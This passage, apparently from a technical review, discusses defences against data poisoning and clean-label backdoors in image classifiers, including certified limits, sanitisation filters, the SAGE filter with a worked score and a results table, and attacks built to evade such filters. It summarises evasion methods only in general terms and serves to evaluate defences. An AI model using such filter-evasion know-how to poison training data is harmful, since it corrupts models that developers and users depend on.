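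The conjecture and the guarantees of partition aggregation both concern one test image at a time. Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could spend the whole budget separately on each test image. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this overestimates the damage from indiscriminate poisoning, because the attacker has to choose a single poison set, and poison that works for one image may be useless for another. Overall accuracy may therefore fall less than the conjecture or the certificates suggest. However, the conjectured limit applies to the best possible defence, and an ordinary network can fail with far less poison.

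### Cleaning the data before training

Developers need not divide their data if they can find and remove the poison. Many filters require no trusted examples and assume only that poisoned images look unusual among mostly clean ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three attacks to get past such filters, including filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation in the data. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of film reviews from 12% to 29%. Both datasets are text, so the figures do not carry over to images. The filters had looked stronger than they were because they stopped many older attacks.

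Other filters compare the data with a trusted set of images that should be clean. They typically need 100 to 1,000 such images, and one uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study's evidence that these filters fail if even 1% of the trusted set is poisoned. Professional annotators in that study missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and altered pixels, so a large trusted set may well contain some.

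SAGE uses a much smaller set that includes confirmed poison. On CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into a feature vector z, and the filter gives each unverified image i the score

Σ_j g_j × exp(τ cos(z_i, z_j)) / Σ_j exp(τ cos(z_i, z_j))

The sums run over the verified images, g_j is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more. If τ is 13 and an image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones, its score is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were only 0.7, its score would be 0.27 and it would stay.

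The table shows results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% is one success. Deep k-NN relies on correct class labels, while Meta-Sift and EPIC need no verified images.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.86% |
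| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.86% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.07% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.52% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.94% |

SAGE clearly detects the most poison, but the attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN missed over 90% of the poisoned images and removed less than 0.5% of the training set, yet the attack's success rate fell by 85 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by almost five. Removing so few images should not have had either effect, so something else probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs.

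SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. It reduced their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13.1% and 46.2%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. Another filter, FLARE, reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

Han and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade SAGE. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that the verified ones reveal little about the rest. Koh and colleagues' experience with earlier filters is a reason to wait for such tests before relying on SAGE.

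Finding the two confirmed poisoned images may be the hardest part. With 1% of the training set poisoned, a defender checking random images would have to inspect about 200 on average to find two, even if they never missed one. At the 0.00025% that sufficed against the LAION-400M model, they would have to inspect about 800,000. SAGE is therefore better suited to a developer who has already traced an attack to some of its images than to one searching a web-scale dataset for the first sign of poison.
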